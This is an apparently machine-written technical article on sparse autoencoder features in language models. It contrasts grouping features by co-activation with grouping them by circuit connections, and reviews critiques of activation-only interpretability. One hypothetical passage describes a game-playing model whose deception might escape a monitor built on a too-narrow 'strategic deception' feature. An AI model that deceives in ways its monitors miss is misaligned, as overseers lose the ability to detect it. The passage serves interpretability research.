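# Circuit structure and semantic structure in sparse autoencoder features

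## What features and circuits are, and how the two structures differ

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts that a person can examine one at a time. These parts are called features, or latents in some papers. Each feature has a direction in the larger network's activation space and an activation value on each input, and it fires when that value is above zero. Researchers mostly name features after the texts they fire on, as with the "Michael Jordan" and "French text" features. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computation.

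Such a name describes the inputs on which the feature fires, but not which earlier parts of the network made it fire or how it affects later parts. Grouping features by the texts they fire on can therefore produce a different map of the network than grouping them by their causes and effects, because two features that fire on the same sentences may push the output in different directions.

Researchers turned to features because neurons are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One possible cause is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. Superposition remains a hypothesis, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*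 (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) stresses, but it motivated the use of sparse autoencoders to find features. Bricken and colleagues split the activity of a 512-neuron layer into 4,096 features in the run they studied most closely, and into as many as 131,072 in others.

### The transformer and its residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position a transformer, the standard architecture for such models, keeps a long vector of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds something to it. Barez and colleagues write layer $\ell$ as two steps:

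$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream entering the layer. The attention module, Attn, moves information between token positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. The equations leave out a normalisation step that rescales the vector. After the last layer, the model turns the stream into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

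Because each step only adds to the residual stream, the stream at any depth equals the token's initial embedding plus everything earlier layers have added. So a component in layer 3 can directly influence one in layer 10, since its contribution stays in the sum unless a later component cancels it.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector $x$ from one place in the network and computes a value for each feature $i$. The decoder then rebuilds $x$ from those values. In the form that Bricken and colleagues used,

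$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i, \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $W_e$ is the encoder's weight matrix, $b_d$ and $b_e$ are constant offsets, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Row $i$ of $W_e$ fixes what the feature detects. The vector $d_i$, a column of the decoder's matrix, is the feature's direction: what it contributes to the rebuilt activation when it fires. Training minimises

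$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)|$$

averaged over a very large number of activation vectors (8 billion in that study). The left-hand term penalises bad reconstruction. The right-hand term penalises activity, so that only a few features fire on any one token, and $\lambda$ sets the trade between the two. Researchers usually also hold each $d_i$ at length one. Barez and colleagues explain why: otherwise the autoencoder could lower its penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$, with no real gain in sparsity. Later designs replace the penalty with a hard cap on the number of active features, or give each feature its own learned threshold.

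This objective does not account for what the rest of the network does with $x$. Bricken and colleagues noted this and used downstream effects as an independent check on the features, since training had ignored those effects. They held that in a good decomposition, a person can interpret both when each feature is active and how it affects later computation, and the two interpretations agree. The objective does not enforce this agreement, so researchers have to test for it.

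(The word "feature" is itself unsettled. Barez and colleagues reserve it for a structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and causally matters to the model's handling of that concept. On that definition a learned unit with no causal role is not a feature at all. The looser usage, in which a feature is any unit that the autoencoder has learned, leaves its role open for investigation.)

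A transcoder has the same two halves as a sparse autoencoder, but it receives the vector that goes into an MLP and learns to predict the vector that comes out. Its features therefore approximate the MLP's computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder's features only describe an activation that has already been computed. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer model and on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they replaced all the MLPs of the 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only about half of a varied set of prompts.

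### Attribution, attribution graphs and ablation

An attribution is an estimate of how much one feature contributed to another feature, or to the output, on a given input. Ameisen and colleagues compute it as a product,

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

in which $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature and $w_{s \to t}$ sums up every linear route from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector. A source that fires at 2.0 through a weight of 0.3 contributes 0.6. For the routes to be linear, the authors freeze two things at the values they had when the real model ran on the prompt: the attention patterns (which positions each position draws on) and the normalisation. They also add correction terms for whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. Under those conditions the input to a feature, before its threshold, is exactly the sum of the contributions that arrive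 at it.

An attribution graph shows every active feature on one prompt as a node and every attribution as an arrow. It also has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the reconstruction errors and the candidate outputs. For example, the 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed features that promote each word's initial, and these feed features that promote "DAG". Attribution graphs are very large before pruning. With the default settings, pruning removes about nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour that the graph explains by about a fifth.

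Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a part of the network's computational graph, made up of components or features and the connections that carry information between them, which together contribute to a behaviour. An attribution graph is one way of proposing a circuit. Its known limitation is that it treats attention patterns as fixed, so it shows what information moved from one position to another but not why the model moved it. For example, the word "National" has hardly any influence in the "DAG" graph, but Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it actually contributes by affecting the attention patterns, which their method cannot detect.

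Ablation tests a proposal of this kind by changing the network. The researcher sets a feature, or a whole group $S$, to zero or to some reference value such as its average, lets the rest of the computation run, and measures the difference:

$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h]})\big)$$

$M$ is a number computed from the output, such as the logit of the correct answer, and $\tilde h$ is the reference value. In the acronym case, Ameisen and colleagues set the features to the negative of their original values rather than to zero. Doing this to the features for one word weakened the features for that word's initial, as expected from the graph. They kept the attention patterns fixed here too, so the experiment, like the graph, leaves out any effect the features have by changing those patterns.

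### Meaning, surface form and role

Semantic structure is how features group by the content of the inputs they fire on. Finding it requires a body of text and a record of each feature's activations on that text. Circuit structure is how features group by what causes them to fire and what they affect downstream. Finding it requires each feature's incoming and outgoing connections, which can come from weights, attributions or interventions.

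Two features can share a label but have different roles in a circuit. Ameisen and colleagues distinguish input features, which are common in early layers and fire on particular tokens, from output features, which are common in late layers and make particular tokens more likely to come next. An input feature that fires on "basketball" and an output feature that promotes it could both fairly be labeled "basketball".

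The literature also uses "semantic" inconsistently. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) counts a feature as semantic when the ten tokens it most promotes are similar in spelling and in the model's embeddings, and when its effect is concentrated on few tokens. This definition concerns the feature's effect on the model's output, so a feature can meet it even if the texts that activate it have no common theme.

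Both structures also differ from surface form, meaning the symbols, script or syntax of a text as opposed to its topic. If a feature fires on "+" and "=" but does not fire on "two plus two equals four", it depends on notation, though someone who had looked only at sums written in symbols might call it an arithmetic feature. Knowing this still only tells us about the feature's inputs. The feature might raise the probability of a digit, mark where one operand ends, signal to later layers that the text is a formula, or do almost nothing, and firing on "+" is compatible with all of these.

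GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, provides a similar case. The LessWrong post *A black box made less opaque part 2* ran short texts through the model in matched forms, such as "8-3", "Eight minus three" and "Three less than eight". Feature 7029 most reliably distinguished simple sums in symbols from other topics, and feature 4163 did the same for those sums in words. The post measured only which features fire. A follow-up, *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, added Gemma 2 9B, a much larger model from Google, and ablated form-specific features. Removing one changed Gemma's output in 2 of 12 conditions for mathematics and 4 of 32 for other subjects. A sharp preference for one notation was therefore a poor guide to whether the output depended on the feature. But an unchanged output is only weak evidence that a feature is unused, because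 other features may do the same job.

Form and meaning are also hard to separate within a single feature. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) selected features for their association with nouns, verbs and other word classes, and found that they also responded to spelling and shared dictionary forms. Noun and verb features overlapped on words that can be either. As words were added to a template sentence one at a time, the number of active features for the matching class grew consistently, as one would hope. But some adjective features were already active on nouns when the sentence contained no adjective. A label such as "noun feature" is therefore a reasonable summary of what a feature responds to, but too imprecise to define it.

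### How the choice of score decides the grouping

Researchers use clustering to group thousands of features. They first compute a similarity score for each pair of features (about 8.4 million pairs for 4,096 features). An algorithm then divides the features into groups so that high scores fall mostly between features in the same group. Algorithms differ in how they divide the features, but the groups can only reflect what the score measures.

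Two scores recur throughout this field. Jaccard similarity compares sets. If $A$ is the set of tokens on which one feature fires and $B$ the set for another, then

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

which runs from 0, for no shared tokens, to 1, for identical sets. It ignores how strongly the features fire. Cosine similarity compares two lists of numbers $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

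It is 1 when the lists are proportional, 0 when they have nothing in common, and negative when they point in opposite directions. The lists' overall magnitude doesn't affect it.

An invented example shows how much the scores can differ. Features P, Q and R each fire on 20 tokens. P and Q fire in cooking recipes and share 18 of their tokens. R fires mostly in railway timetables and shares only 2 tokens with P. Two features later in the network promote digits and line breaks, respectively. On average, P contributes 0.9 to the digit feature and 0.1 to the line-break feature, Q contributes 0.1 and 0.9, and R contributes 0.8 and 0.2.

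| Pair | Shared tokens | Jaccard similarity of tokens | Cosine similarity of contributions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P and Q | 18 | 18/22 = 0.82 | 0.22 |
| P and R | 2 | 2/38 = 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Q and R | at most 4 | at most 4/36 = 0.11 | 0.35 |

The cosine for P and Q is (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) divided by the product of the two lengths, which is 0.18/0.82, or about 0.22. If any pair scoring above 0.5 goes into one group, co-activation (firing on the same tokens) groups P with Q and leaves R alone, while connectivity groups P with R and leaves Q alone. Both groupings are correct, but they are useful for different questions. Someone asking which features respond to recipes wants {P, Q}, and someone asking what makes the model write a digit wants {P, R}.

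The example is simpler than real data. It has two downstream features, while a real network has many thousands. It also covers only the outgoing half of circuit structure. P and R have similar effects, but quite different earlier features might cause them to fire, and a score that included causes could separate them again. Cosine similarity would also rate P as a perfect match for a feature with contributions of (0.09, 0.01), even though that feature's effects are a tenth as large.

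Scores based on connections are not always independent of scores based on firing. An attribution multiplies a weight by an activation, so its average over many texts depends partly on which features fire in them. Ameisen and colleagues found that many large raw weights between features have no practical effect because the features never fire together. Weighting the connections by how often the features fire together made the strongest ones far easier to interpret. It also changed the ranking of connections by more than removing the spurious ones would explain.

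Published groupings also depend on the similarity score. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles, 2026) describes each of a set of GPT-2 Small features by a small graph of the tokens that occur near its strong activations, linking tokens that occur close together. Clustering the features by graph similarity recovered families for punctuation, for languages and scripts, and for code-like templates. Clustering the same features by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions did not recover these families. On a measure called alphabetic purity, the graphs scored 0.516 and the decoder directions 0.000. However, the corpus was synthetic, and the families largely reflect surface form, which a token-based score is well suited to detect. The zero is not evidence that decoder directions lack other kinds of structure.

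Even when compared only by their activations, two features may match only partly. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) describes two features from separately trained autoencoders that have the same top tokens, "mom", "dad" and "my". The paper matches the two sets of features by how much of each feature's activity (weighted by energy, a measure of its strength) the other set can account for. On documents about families, 98.75% of the first feature's share went to the second, but this covered only 54.76% of the second's. Nearly half of the second feature corresponds to something else, which the top tokens don't show.

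The tension between the two structures is clearest when people group the nodes of a circuit. Ameisen and colleagues merge features into supernodes, which they treat as single units. They choose the criterion to suit the claim, grouping features by similar contexts in one case, similar effects on the output in another, and similar connections in a third. In the acronym prompt, three features respond to the word "digital" in different letter cases and contexts. They merge these features because all three feed the same later features, and only the word's first letter, D, matters for this prompt. For a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, they placed in the "Michael Jordan" supernode a feature that fires more strongly on the word "synergy" than on his name. A score based on what the feature usually fires on would probably not have put it there. They also tried automatic clustering, by decoder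 vectors and by the graph's connections, but no automated method covered all the groupings they needed.

Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, propose to automate the step with a single distance. They project each feature's distribution of activations into a shared space and measure how much one distribution would have to shift to become the other. They use this distance both to match features across layers and to compress circuits into supernodes, and report better results than baselines that rely on decoder vectors or a language model's judgement. However, because the distance is semantic by construction, it provides little basis for distinguishing features like P and Q, which fire together but do different things.

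Each kind of evidence can in principle answer a different question. Records of firing can show which inputs a feature fires on and which features fire together. They can also refute a label, but many different computations could produce the same records. Matched texts, with the same content in different notation or the same notation with different content, can show whether a feature follows form or topic. Weights can show which influences are possible, on any input, but not whether they ever occur. Attributions can show which of those influences operated on a particular prompt, within the limits of the linear approximation and the frozen attention patterns. Ablation can show that a behaviour depends on a group of features. The reverse test, which leaves the group intact and sets everything else to reference values, can show that the group is enough to produce the behaviour. Either test can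 mislead when several parts of the network do the same work, since removing one of them may then change nothing.

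## Why activations alone may not reveal a model's computation

A sparse autoencoder's objective ignores what the network later does with its activations. In 2025, Chughtai and Bushnaq of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research argued that ignoring this undermines activation space interpretability, their term for research that decomposes each layer's activations in isolation, whether with sparse autoencoders, with principal component analysis (PCA, which finds the directions along which data vary most), or neuron by neuron. In their view, such work is likely to find features of the activations rather than features of the model.

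The features of a layer's activations are the parts that describe its activation vectors most compactly, while the features of the model are the parts that make its computation look simplest. If every feature is a node in a causal graph of the whole network, with an edge wherever one feature helps to compute another, then the model's features are the ones that give the graph few edges and clean modules. The autoencoder's objective is closer to describing the activations compactly. A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* notes that the sparsity loss relates to the description length of the activations, and suspects that minimising this is the wrong goal for understanding the model.

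A method that receives only one layer's activations can use only their statistical structure. Chughtai and Bushnaq claim that some of this structure plays no part in the model's computation, and that some of the computation's structure does not appear in any single layer's activations. If both claims are right, the method will sometimes return parts that the model does not use and miss parts that it does use. Chughtai and Bushnaq support these claims with four problems, mostly worked through on invented networks.

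### Structure that comes from the data

A network could compute some function of two numbers, $x$ and $y$, that always fall on a complicated curve in the data, without ever using that relationship. Anyone who studies the activations will still find the curve, because activations are transformed inputs. Chughtai and Bushnaq expect the same in language models, because real text reflects far more statistical relationships than a finite network can use, and the unused ones still pass into the activations.

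An earlier LessWrong post, *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* (2024), considers a language model trained on a corpus without Wikipedia. If researchers then train an autoencoder on the model's activations over text that includes Wikipedia, the autoencoder will probably learn a feature for Wikipedia's citation syntax, though nothing in the model's training would have led it to dedicate a direction to that syntax. In the post's second example, an autoencoder trained on a model's play in Civilization and Risk might find a "strategic deception" feature because the deceptive moves in those games cluster together, when the behaviour really comes from a broader "power dynamics" feature. A monitor built on the narrower feature would miss deception elsewhere.

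Both cases are hypothetical. As evidence, Chughtai and Bushnaq note that the features an autoencoder finds depend heavily on the dataset it is trained on. That fits their claim, but it would also happen if each dataset exposed a different subset of the model's own features. Reports that autoencoders find interpretable features in transformers with random weights also fit their claim, although a reply to *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* attributes part of that result to the automated labelling.

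Changing a feature's value and checking whether the output changes as expected can show that later layers respond to something near that feature's direction, but not that the feature is one of the model's own units. One commenter considered this test more or less sufficient, but the authors replied that a direction close to a true feature would also pass it. For example, moving the activations one unit along a direction whose cosine similarity to the true one is 0.8 also moves them 0.8 units along the true one.

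Transcoders have this problem too. If an MLP only rotates the plane containing the curve, a transcoder could still split the curve into segments and give each segment a feature. A commenter raised this case, and the authors agreed.

Another commenter raised the opposite objection, that weights cannot replace records of what features fire on. Someone could know every weight of a classifier that separates A from B and still have no idea whether it is safe, without knowing what A and B are. The records provide that information.

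### A dictionary that differs from the model's

An autoencoder's dictionary is the set of directions it learns. If activations lie along a curve that winds through a ten-dimensional space, an autoencoder with 500 features can approximate the curve well by giving each feature a short segment. But the model's later layers might work with 100 directions, which cover most of the curve coarsely and a few crucial stretches very finely. Few features in the autoencoder's dictionary would then correspond to those directions, even though both sets describe the same curve. The activations don't show which stretches matter for the task.

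Chughtai and Bushnaq report segment features of this kind in GPT-2 Small, where an autoencoder on the first layer's input divides up the model's curved encoding of token position. They add that this curve was unusually easy to recognise.

Autoencoders of different sizes also learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones and found that some carried information the smaller ones lacked. They then trained an autoencoder on the decoder directions of another autoencoder and found that a larger autoencoder's features often break down into combinations of a smaller one's features. So the dictionaries are neither complete nor made of indivisible parts. If the model has a single dictionary of its own, most of these cannot match it, and comparing autoencoders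 with each other cannot show which one does, if any.

One commenter replied that problems like this are milder than they sound. Researchers would have the right features, only divided differently from the way the model divides them, and it can be useful to analyse a computation at more than one level of detail. Bushnaq answered that the same defence works for neurons. Every feature of the model is some combination of neuron activations, and neurons lose no information, but nobody concludes from this that neurons are good units of explanation. Autoencoders, by contrast, always leave a reconstruction error, which he considers large. The best result he knew of, OpenAI's autoencoder for GPT-4 with 16 million features, left the model performing like one trained with a tenth of the compute.

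The commenter argued that people can read autoencoder features but not neurons, and that knowing which concepts a model represents would be a great achievement even without knowing how the model divides them. I think much of the disagreement is about purpose. Either division is enough to find out whether the model represents "red" at all, but the choice matters a good deal for finding out which parts of the network make the model write "red".

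### Attributes and their combinations

The third problem concerns objects with several attributes, and a small example shows exactly where the information is missing. Suppose that a layer represents shapes in three colours (red, blue, green) and three forms (circle, square, triangle). Each of the six values has its own direction, of length one and at right angles to the others, and the activation for an object is the sum of its two directions. An autoencoder could learn six features, one per value. It could also learn nine, one per combination, because

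$$c_{\text{red}} + s_{\text{square}} \;=\; \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{c_{\text{red}} + s_{\text{square}}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

On the left, two features fire at 1. On the right, a single "red square" feature of length one fires at $\sqrt{2}$.

| | One feature per value | One feature per combination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Features in the dictionary | 6 | 9 |
| Features active on a red square | 2 | 1 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
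| Sparsity penalty, in units of λ | 2 | 1.41 |
| Features that can make a later "red" unit fire | 1 | 3 |
| Features that make a later "red square" unit fire | 2, both needed | 1 |

The later "red" unit reads along the direction $c_{\text{red}}$. The later "red square" unit sums its input along $c_{\text{red}}$ and $s_{\text{square}}$ and fires only if the total exceeds 1.

Reconstruction error does not distinguish the dictionaries, and the sparsity penalty favours combinations whenever the autoencoder is large enough to represent all nine. Two networks could be identical up to this layer, but after it one could have only units for single colours and forms, and the other only units for combinations. Their activations at this layer would be the same, so the same training run would produce the same autoencoder for both, even though the simplest account of the later computation differs between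 them.

Chughtai and Bushnaq's example has two colours and two forms. They doubt that adjusting the sparsity penalty would help, since combinations are sparser at any setting, and they think that building in a preference for separate attributes would assume the answer. They do not claim that autoencoders always learn combinations. If three values of each attribute were present at once, a dictionary of combinations would have nine active features, and a dictionary of separate values would have only six. Bushnaq expects a well-tuned autoencoder to learn the separate values in such a case. But the model might still compute with the combinations, because it does not have to use the sparsest description.

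*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo et al., 2024) studies a toy network that compresses four features into a two-dimensional activation space. The features form two pairs, and each input contains one feature from each pair. In the network's activations, each pair has its own axis, with its two members pointing in opposite directions. Sparse autoencoders trained on these activations mostly learned the diagonals, which represent combinations of one feature from each pair. Changing the learning rate or the strength of the sparsity penalty did not reliably prevent this, nor did adding a penalty on features that are not at right angles to each other.

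A commenter objected that the data made this outcome likely. In one dataset, the two features in an input always had equal strength, so only the four diagonal directions occurred. Anders conceded that the autoencoder was not really learning composed features on this data. In the other dataset, the strengths varied independently. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average penalty is 1 for the axes and about 0.94 for the diagonals, so the objective still slightly favors the diagonals.

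The team also ran a version in which three-quarters of the inputs contained a single feature. The same arithmetic then gives 0.625 for the axes and about 0.77 for the diagonals, so the objective should now favour the true features. The autoencoders did find them more often, but not reliably. This suggests that training can miss the true features even when the objective favours them.

The two-by-two case is also special because both dictionaries need four features. With ten values per attribute, a dictionary of separate values needs 20 features and a dictionary of combinations needs 100, and each combination occurs in only one input in a hundred. Anders and colleagues expect autoencoders to learn the separate values when combinations are that rare, but they left testing this for future work.

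Jake Mendel, who had written about feature geometry at Apollo Research, replied that the compositional case does not obviously require looking at later layers. In principle, someone could notice from the activations alone that the space splits into a colour part and a form part. He suggested that sensible assumptions of this kind might recover most of a model's features, with only odd cases needing information from later layers, and he saw nothing in the post that ruled this out. The authors granted that their argument is not conclusive, but answered that finding compositional structure in the activations doesn't show that the model uses it. The split into colour and form is equally visible in both of the networks above.

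In this example, an attribution graph built from combinations would still be accurate, because the contributions of "red circle", "red square" and "red triangle" to the later "red" unit add up to exactly what a "red" feature would have contributed. But with a hundred shapes, the unit would have a hundred incoming connections where one would do, and a reader would have to notice that they all amount to "red".

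### Artefacts of approximating a function

Suppose that an MLP layer with ten neurons receives a number $x$ and has to output roughly $x^2$. Each neuron computes a line with one bend in it, and the output adds up the ten bent lines:

$$x^2 \approx \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a_k x + b_k)$$

Later layers receive only the weighted sum, so the only direction that matters in the ten-dimensional activation space is the one given by the weights $w_k$. The rest of the structure is a by-product of building a smooth curve out of bent lines. An autoencoder or PCA will find directions that describe the by-products as well, and probably none of them will be the direction given by $w_k$.

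Anyone can read the right direction off the output weights in this example, so Chughtai and Bushnaq also describe a larger case, in which an MLP with 40,000 neurons computes 80,000 functions, each spread over ten neurons. The average neuron helps compute twenty functions, and the functions' subspaces overlap. The directions an autoencoder finds would still cluster somewhat around those subspaces, so each would fire on related inputs and look more or less meaningful to someone reading its top examples, but their connections to the next layer would be tangled. If this happens in real models, it would produce features with plausible semantic structure but almost no usable circuit structure.

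The commenter who had defended differently divided features was not very worried. The commenter argued that five or ten features that jointly rebuild $x^2$ would at least fire on the inputs where the model computes it, and would do harm only if such features dominated the dictionary. The commenter tentatively thought, based on existing results, that they do not, and also suggested that transcoders could recover $x^2$ further downstream. Bushnaq thought transcoders probably could in theory, but expected the standard version to struggle because it would have to combine many features.

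Someone else worked through the toy example and found that the missing direction can be recovered by taking the gradient of the output with respect to the activations, which is always a multiple of the output weights. This works because the gradient contains information about the later computation, which, according to the paper, the activations lack.

### Whether a model has one set of features

The argument so far assumes that the model has features of its own, which a better method could find. Lewis Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, questioned this assumption in 2024. He distinguishes two versions of the linear representation hypothesis. The weak version says that networks represent many of their variables as directions in activation space, and Smith considers it well supported. The strong version says that the whole computation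 consists of operations on such directions. A further assumption, monosemanticity, is that each direction stands for something a person can understand in isolation. Together, the strong version and monosemanticity imply that a long enough list of features would describe the model completely, which Smith calls the strong feature hypothesis. Plans to make a model safe by listing its features and checking each one depend on something like this hypothesis, though Smith was unsure how many researchers would defend it outright.

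One of Smith's objections is that a feature may have a clear role without corresponding to anything in the text. A loop counter in a program, for example, does a definite job, but a list of the inputs on which it is high would be baffling. He also reports that, in his own work on small language models called Pythia, certain features marked nouns as singular or plural within a circuit for relative clauses. Many of them seemed to have a narrower meaning when judged by the texts on which they fired most strongly. Smith concludes that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, and that this use need not be the same everywhere. The Pythia observation is informal, but it is a direct example of a feature's role in a circuit differing from the label its top examples suggest.

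His other main objection is that a network can act on knowledge that it does not store as any feature. For example, a chess program may choose one move over another because a deep search scored it higher, and no single part of the program represents that reason. In such cases the circuit is primary, and features are at most its by-products.

A commenter asked what experiment could distinguish "the features aren't linear" from "the features are linear but no human can interpret them". Smith replied that the hypothesis would be weakened by a structure that has an obvious algorithmic function but doesn't fit the model of one-dimensional features. He pointed to research on multi-dimensional features. In a later review of his essay, he wrote that he should have been more confident. He now regards autoencoders as approximate tools for exploration.

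Bushnaq has an objection that applies even if every feature is a single number with its own direction. Suppose that a model has a thousand animal features, such as "elephant" and "parrot", inside a fifty-dimensional space whose axes are attributes such as size and furriness. Any activation in that space is then a sum over animals and also a sum over attributes:

$$a \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{1000} c_i f_i \;=\; \sum_{j=1}^{50} c'_j f'_j$$

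Some circuits look up facts about elephants and read along the elephant direction. Others read along an attribute direction, such as a circuit that connects furry animals with allergies. The animals and the attributes are both features of the model, but no single dictionary can contain them all at their true values, because each set sums to $a$ and together they sum to $2a$. Halving every value would correct the total but make the circuit graph misleading, because the elephant circuit would appear to get half its input from "elephant" and half from fifty attributes. If the dictionary contained only animals, the furriness circuit could need a thousand connections.

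A critic responded that elephants in this scheme are only bundles of attributes, so the attributes are the real units and the model could not represent a tiny elephant. Bushnaq disagreed, arguing that the model could add the "tiny" direction to the elephant direction, with interference on the order of $1/\sqrt{50}$ (about 0.14), or give the tiny elephant its own point. He added that calling attributes the real units would not make the elephant circuit any easier to find in a graph built from them. He guesses that the situation is common because he sees little reason for circuits to share one set of directions, but his example is a sketch without measurements.

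### Where the feature directions lie

Mendel (2024), in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, argues that sparse autoencoders would leave something unexplained even if they reconstructed activations exactly and every feature had a correct label. Someone could use the labels to build a copy of the activation space in which the same features fire on the same texts but point in more or less random directions. According to Mendel, this copy would contain less relevant information and be less useful to a model. His clearest evidence is that researchers have found the days of the week arranged in a circle, in calendar order. Superposition attributes overlap between directions to crowding, which doesn't explain the order. Scherlis, reviewing the post later, agreed that the similarities between directions have rich semantic content that the theory behind sparse autoencoders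 doesn't account for.

Mendel also offers a thought experiment on why autoencoders might succeed without finding a model's real units. In a space where the distance between two sentences always equals their difference in meaning, sentences about blue boats would lie near sentences about other blue things and near sentences about other boats. A clustering method would produce a "blue" cluster and a "boat" cluster, both easy to label. But these clusters would result from how the space is arranged, and the space would not have been built from them. If training an autoencoder resembles clustering, we would see interpretable features whether or not the model computes with them. Mendel thinks the next theory may well replace superposition instead of adding to it.

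It is unclear how much geometry of this sort exists. One of the researchers who found the circles said that most of the feature groups they examined did not look interesting. Among about 2,000 groups from the language model Mistral 7B, only the days of the week and the months clearly did. The team had grouped features by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. Grouping them by how often they fire together did not produce interesting clusters. The researcher acknowledged that the method, which relied on people looking at thousands of plots, could have missed a lot.

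### What the argument proves

Two networks can have identical activations at one layer but different later layers, so a method that receives only that layer's activations cannot always determine which features the rest of the model uses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states a related limit. If two features always occur together in the data, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

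The invented examples do not show how often autoencoders get real models wrong. Training shapes the early and late layers of a network together, so the activations at one layer may well contain traces of how later layers use them, and sparsity may be a good enough guide to those uses most of the time. Testing this requires measuring, in particular models, whether an autoencoder's features give simpler connections to later layers than other decompositions of the same activations, and whether changing those features has the effects that their labels predict.

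Chughtai and Bushnaq proposed giving decomposition methods more information, such as activations or gradients from several layers, or starting from the weights, as *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) does. They doubted that any public technique in its standard form could handle all four of the problems they raised.

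## Grouping features by when they fire

Researchers can group features with the least compute by recording when each one fires and clustering those that fire together more often than they would by chance. This method needs no weights, gradients or interventions, so they can apply it to hundreds of thousands of features at once. But it relies on the same activations that Chughtai and Bushnaq consider insufficient, so the groups may reflect regularities in the text that the model never uses.

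### From counts to scores

A researcher first decides what counts as firing. A feature can count as firing when its activation is above zero, above a fixed higher value, above a set fraction of its own maximum, or among the strongest few at that position. The researcher also chooses a window, because two features can fire on the same token or only in the same passage. A feature for opening brackets and one for the keyword "return" never fire on the same token, but they often fire in the same stretch of code, so only a wide window links them.

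Each pair of features then yields four counts: the windows in which both fire ($m_{11}$), only the first fires ($m_{10}$), only the second fires ($m_{01}$), and neither fires ($m_{00}$). Jaccard similarity ignores the last count, while the phi coefficient uses all four:

$$\phi = \frac{m_{11}m_{00} - m_{10}m_{01}}{\sqrt{(m_{11}+m_{10})(m_{01}+m_{00})(m_{11}+m_{01})(m_{10}+m_{00})}}$$

This is the ordinary correlation between two on/off variables. It is 0 when the features overlap exactly as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always fire together. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the rate of joint firing with the rate that chance predicts:

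$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j) = \log_2 \frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

A PMI of 0 means chance level, and each further unit means a doubling. Invented counts for four pairs of features over 10,000 passages show how far the scores can diverge:

| First feature fires in | Second feature fires in | Both fire in | Jaccard | Phi | PMI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 11.3 |
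| 5,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 3.3 |

Jaccard similarity is the same for the first three pairs, although in one of them each feature fires in half of all passages, and the 2,500 passages they share are no more than expected by chance. PMI is highest for the pair with a single shared passage, which could easily be a coincidence. The feature that fires in 50 passages fires only where its partner does, but their Jaccard similarity is close to zero because the partner fires in many other passages.

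### From scores to groups

The scores define a graph with a node for each feature and an edge for each pair, weighted by the pair's score. Spectral clustering is designed to split this graph into groups while cutting little edge weight relative to the groups' sizes. It computes a few eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the scores, which give each feature a short list of coordinates. Strongly linked features end up close together, and a standard clustering algorithm then divides the features into groups. The researcher has to choose the number of groups in advance.

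Community detection does not need that number. It searches for the division with the highest modularity, which compares the edge weight inside groups with what a random graph would have if every node kept its total edge weight:

$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left(A_{ij} - \gamma\,\frac{k_i k_j}{2m}\right)\delta(c_i, c_j)$$

$A_{ij}$ is the weight of the edge between features $i$ and $j$, $k_i$ is the total weight of $i$'s edges, and $m$ is the total weight in the graph. The last factor is 1 if both features are in the same group and 0 otherwise. The resolution $\gamma$ is normally 1, and raising it favours smaller groups.

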